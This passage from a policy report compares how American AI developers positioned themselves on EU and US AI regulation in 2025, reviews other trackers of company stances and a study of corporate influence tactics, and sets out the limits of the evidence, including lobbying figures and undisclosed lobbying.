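In 2025, American developers complied with EU rules in Europe but gave very little sign of wanting them adopted elsewhere. They could in theory have helped the rules spread by lobbying for them at home, if only to burden their rivals. But OpenAI cited its European compliance as a reason for California to require nothing further of it, and Google asked the US government to resist burdensome foreign rules. Anthropic did support similar duties at home, but its safety framework was older than the Code, so the EU rules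 had little to do with its support.

### Other comparisons of the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) is the closest thing to a systematic comparison of EU and US positions. It records developers' positions on individual measures, including the AI Act, SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE and preemption. The July edition covered seven companies, including two Chinese ones but not Microsoft or Amazon. The November edition counts Meta as an opponent of RAISE only because three affiliated groups opposed the bill. Its recap of the summer also lists xAI as having no public stance on the AI Act, which was out of date by the end of July.

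*AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* sorts companies into supporters and opponents of preemption. This leaves out what would have replaced the state laws, which was the point on which Anthropic and the moratorium's supporters disagreed.

Academic work has so far studied corporate influence more than consistency. TUN's *Study* summarises a peer-reviewed paper by researchers at Edinburgh, Trinity College Dublin, Delft and Carnegie Mellon. They analysed 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the negotiations over the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of 27 known patterns of corporate influence, and compared the companies' tactics to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. This method can show that such tactics are common in coverage of AI policy, but not whether a company took different positions in Brussels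 and Washington, because none of the four events was American and the researchers counted tactics rather than positions on particular duties.

### Limits of the evidence

Seven companies are too few to separate five explanations that may work together, although they include most of the leading American developers and so are enough for a reasonable description of that group. Anthropic, for example, differs from the others in its founders, its customers and its relations with the White House, and no other company shares just one of those features with it. The developers' submissions are also a tiny share of the 10,068 comments on the Action Plan listed by NITRD, the federal office that hosts them.

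The seven companies also did not decide independently. They belong to overlapping trade associations and watch each other closely. Once a few large developers had said they would sign the Code, the others would stand out more if they refused.

The public record is also incomplete. Of the 41 pairs of positions classified in the company sections, 24 fall under "insufficient evidence", and Microsoft and Amazon account for half of those. Companies wrote most of the available documents for publication, so they could leave out anything embarrassing.

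Lobbying leaves much less evidence of companies' positions. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026) puts spending on AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025. According to Energy Daily, the advocacy group Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists working on AI in a single year, a quarter of the total. These figures show how much effort companies put into lobbying but not what they asked for.

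The missing evidence probably makes the companies look friendlier to regulation than they were. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against the part of the AI Act that concerned them but seem to have avoided opposing it in public. Google's and Microsoft's identical requests on discrimination became public only because campaigners obtained confidential papers. Similar papers from meetings in Washington and Sacramento could change several of the classifications, most easily those of the companies that said least.
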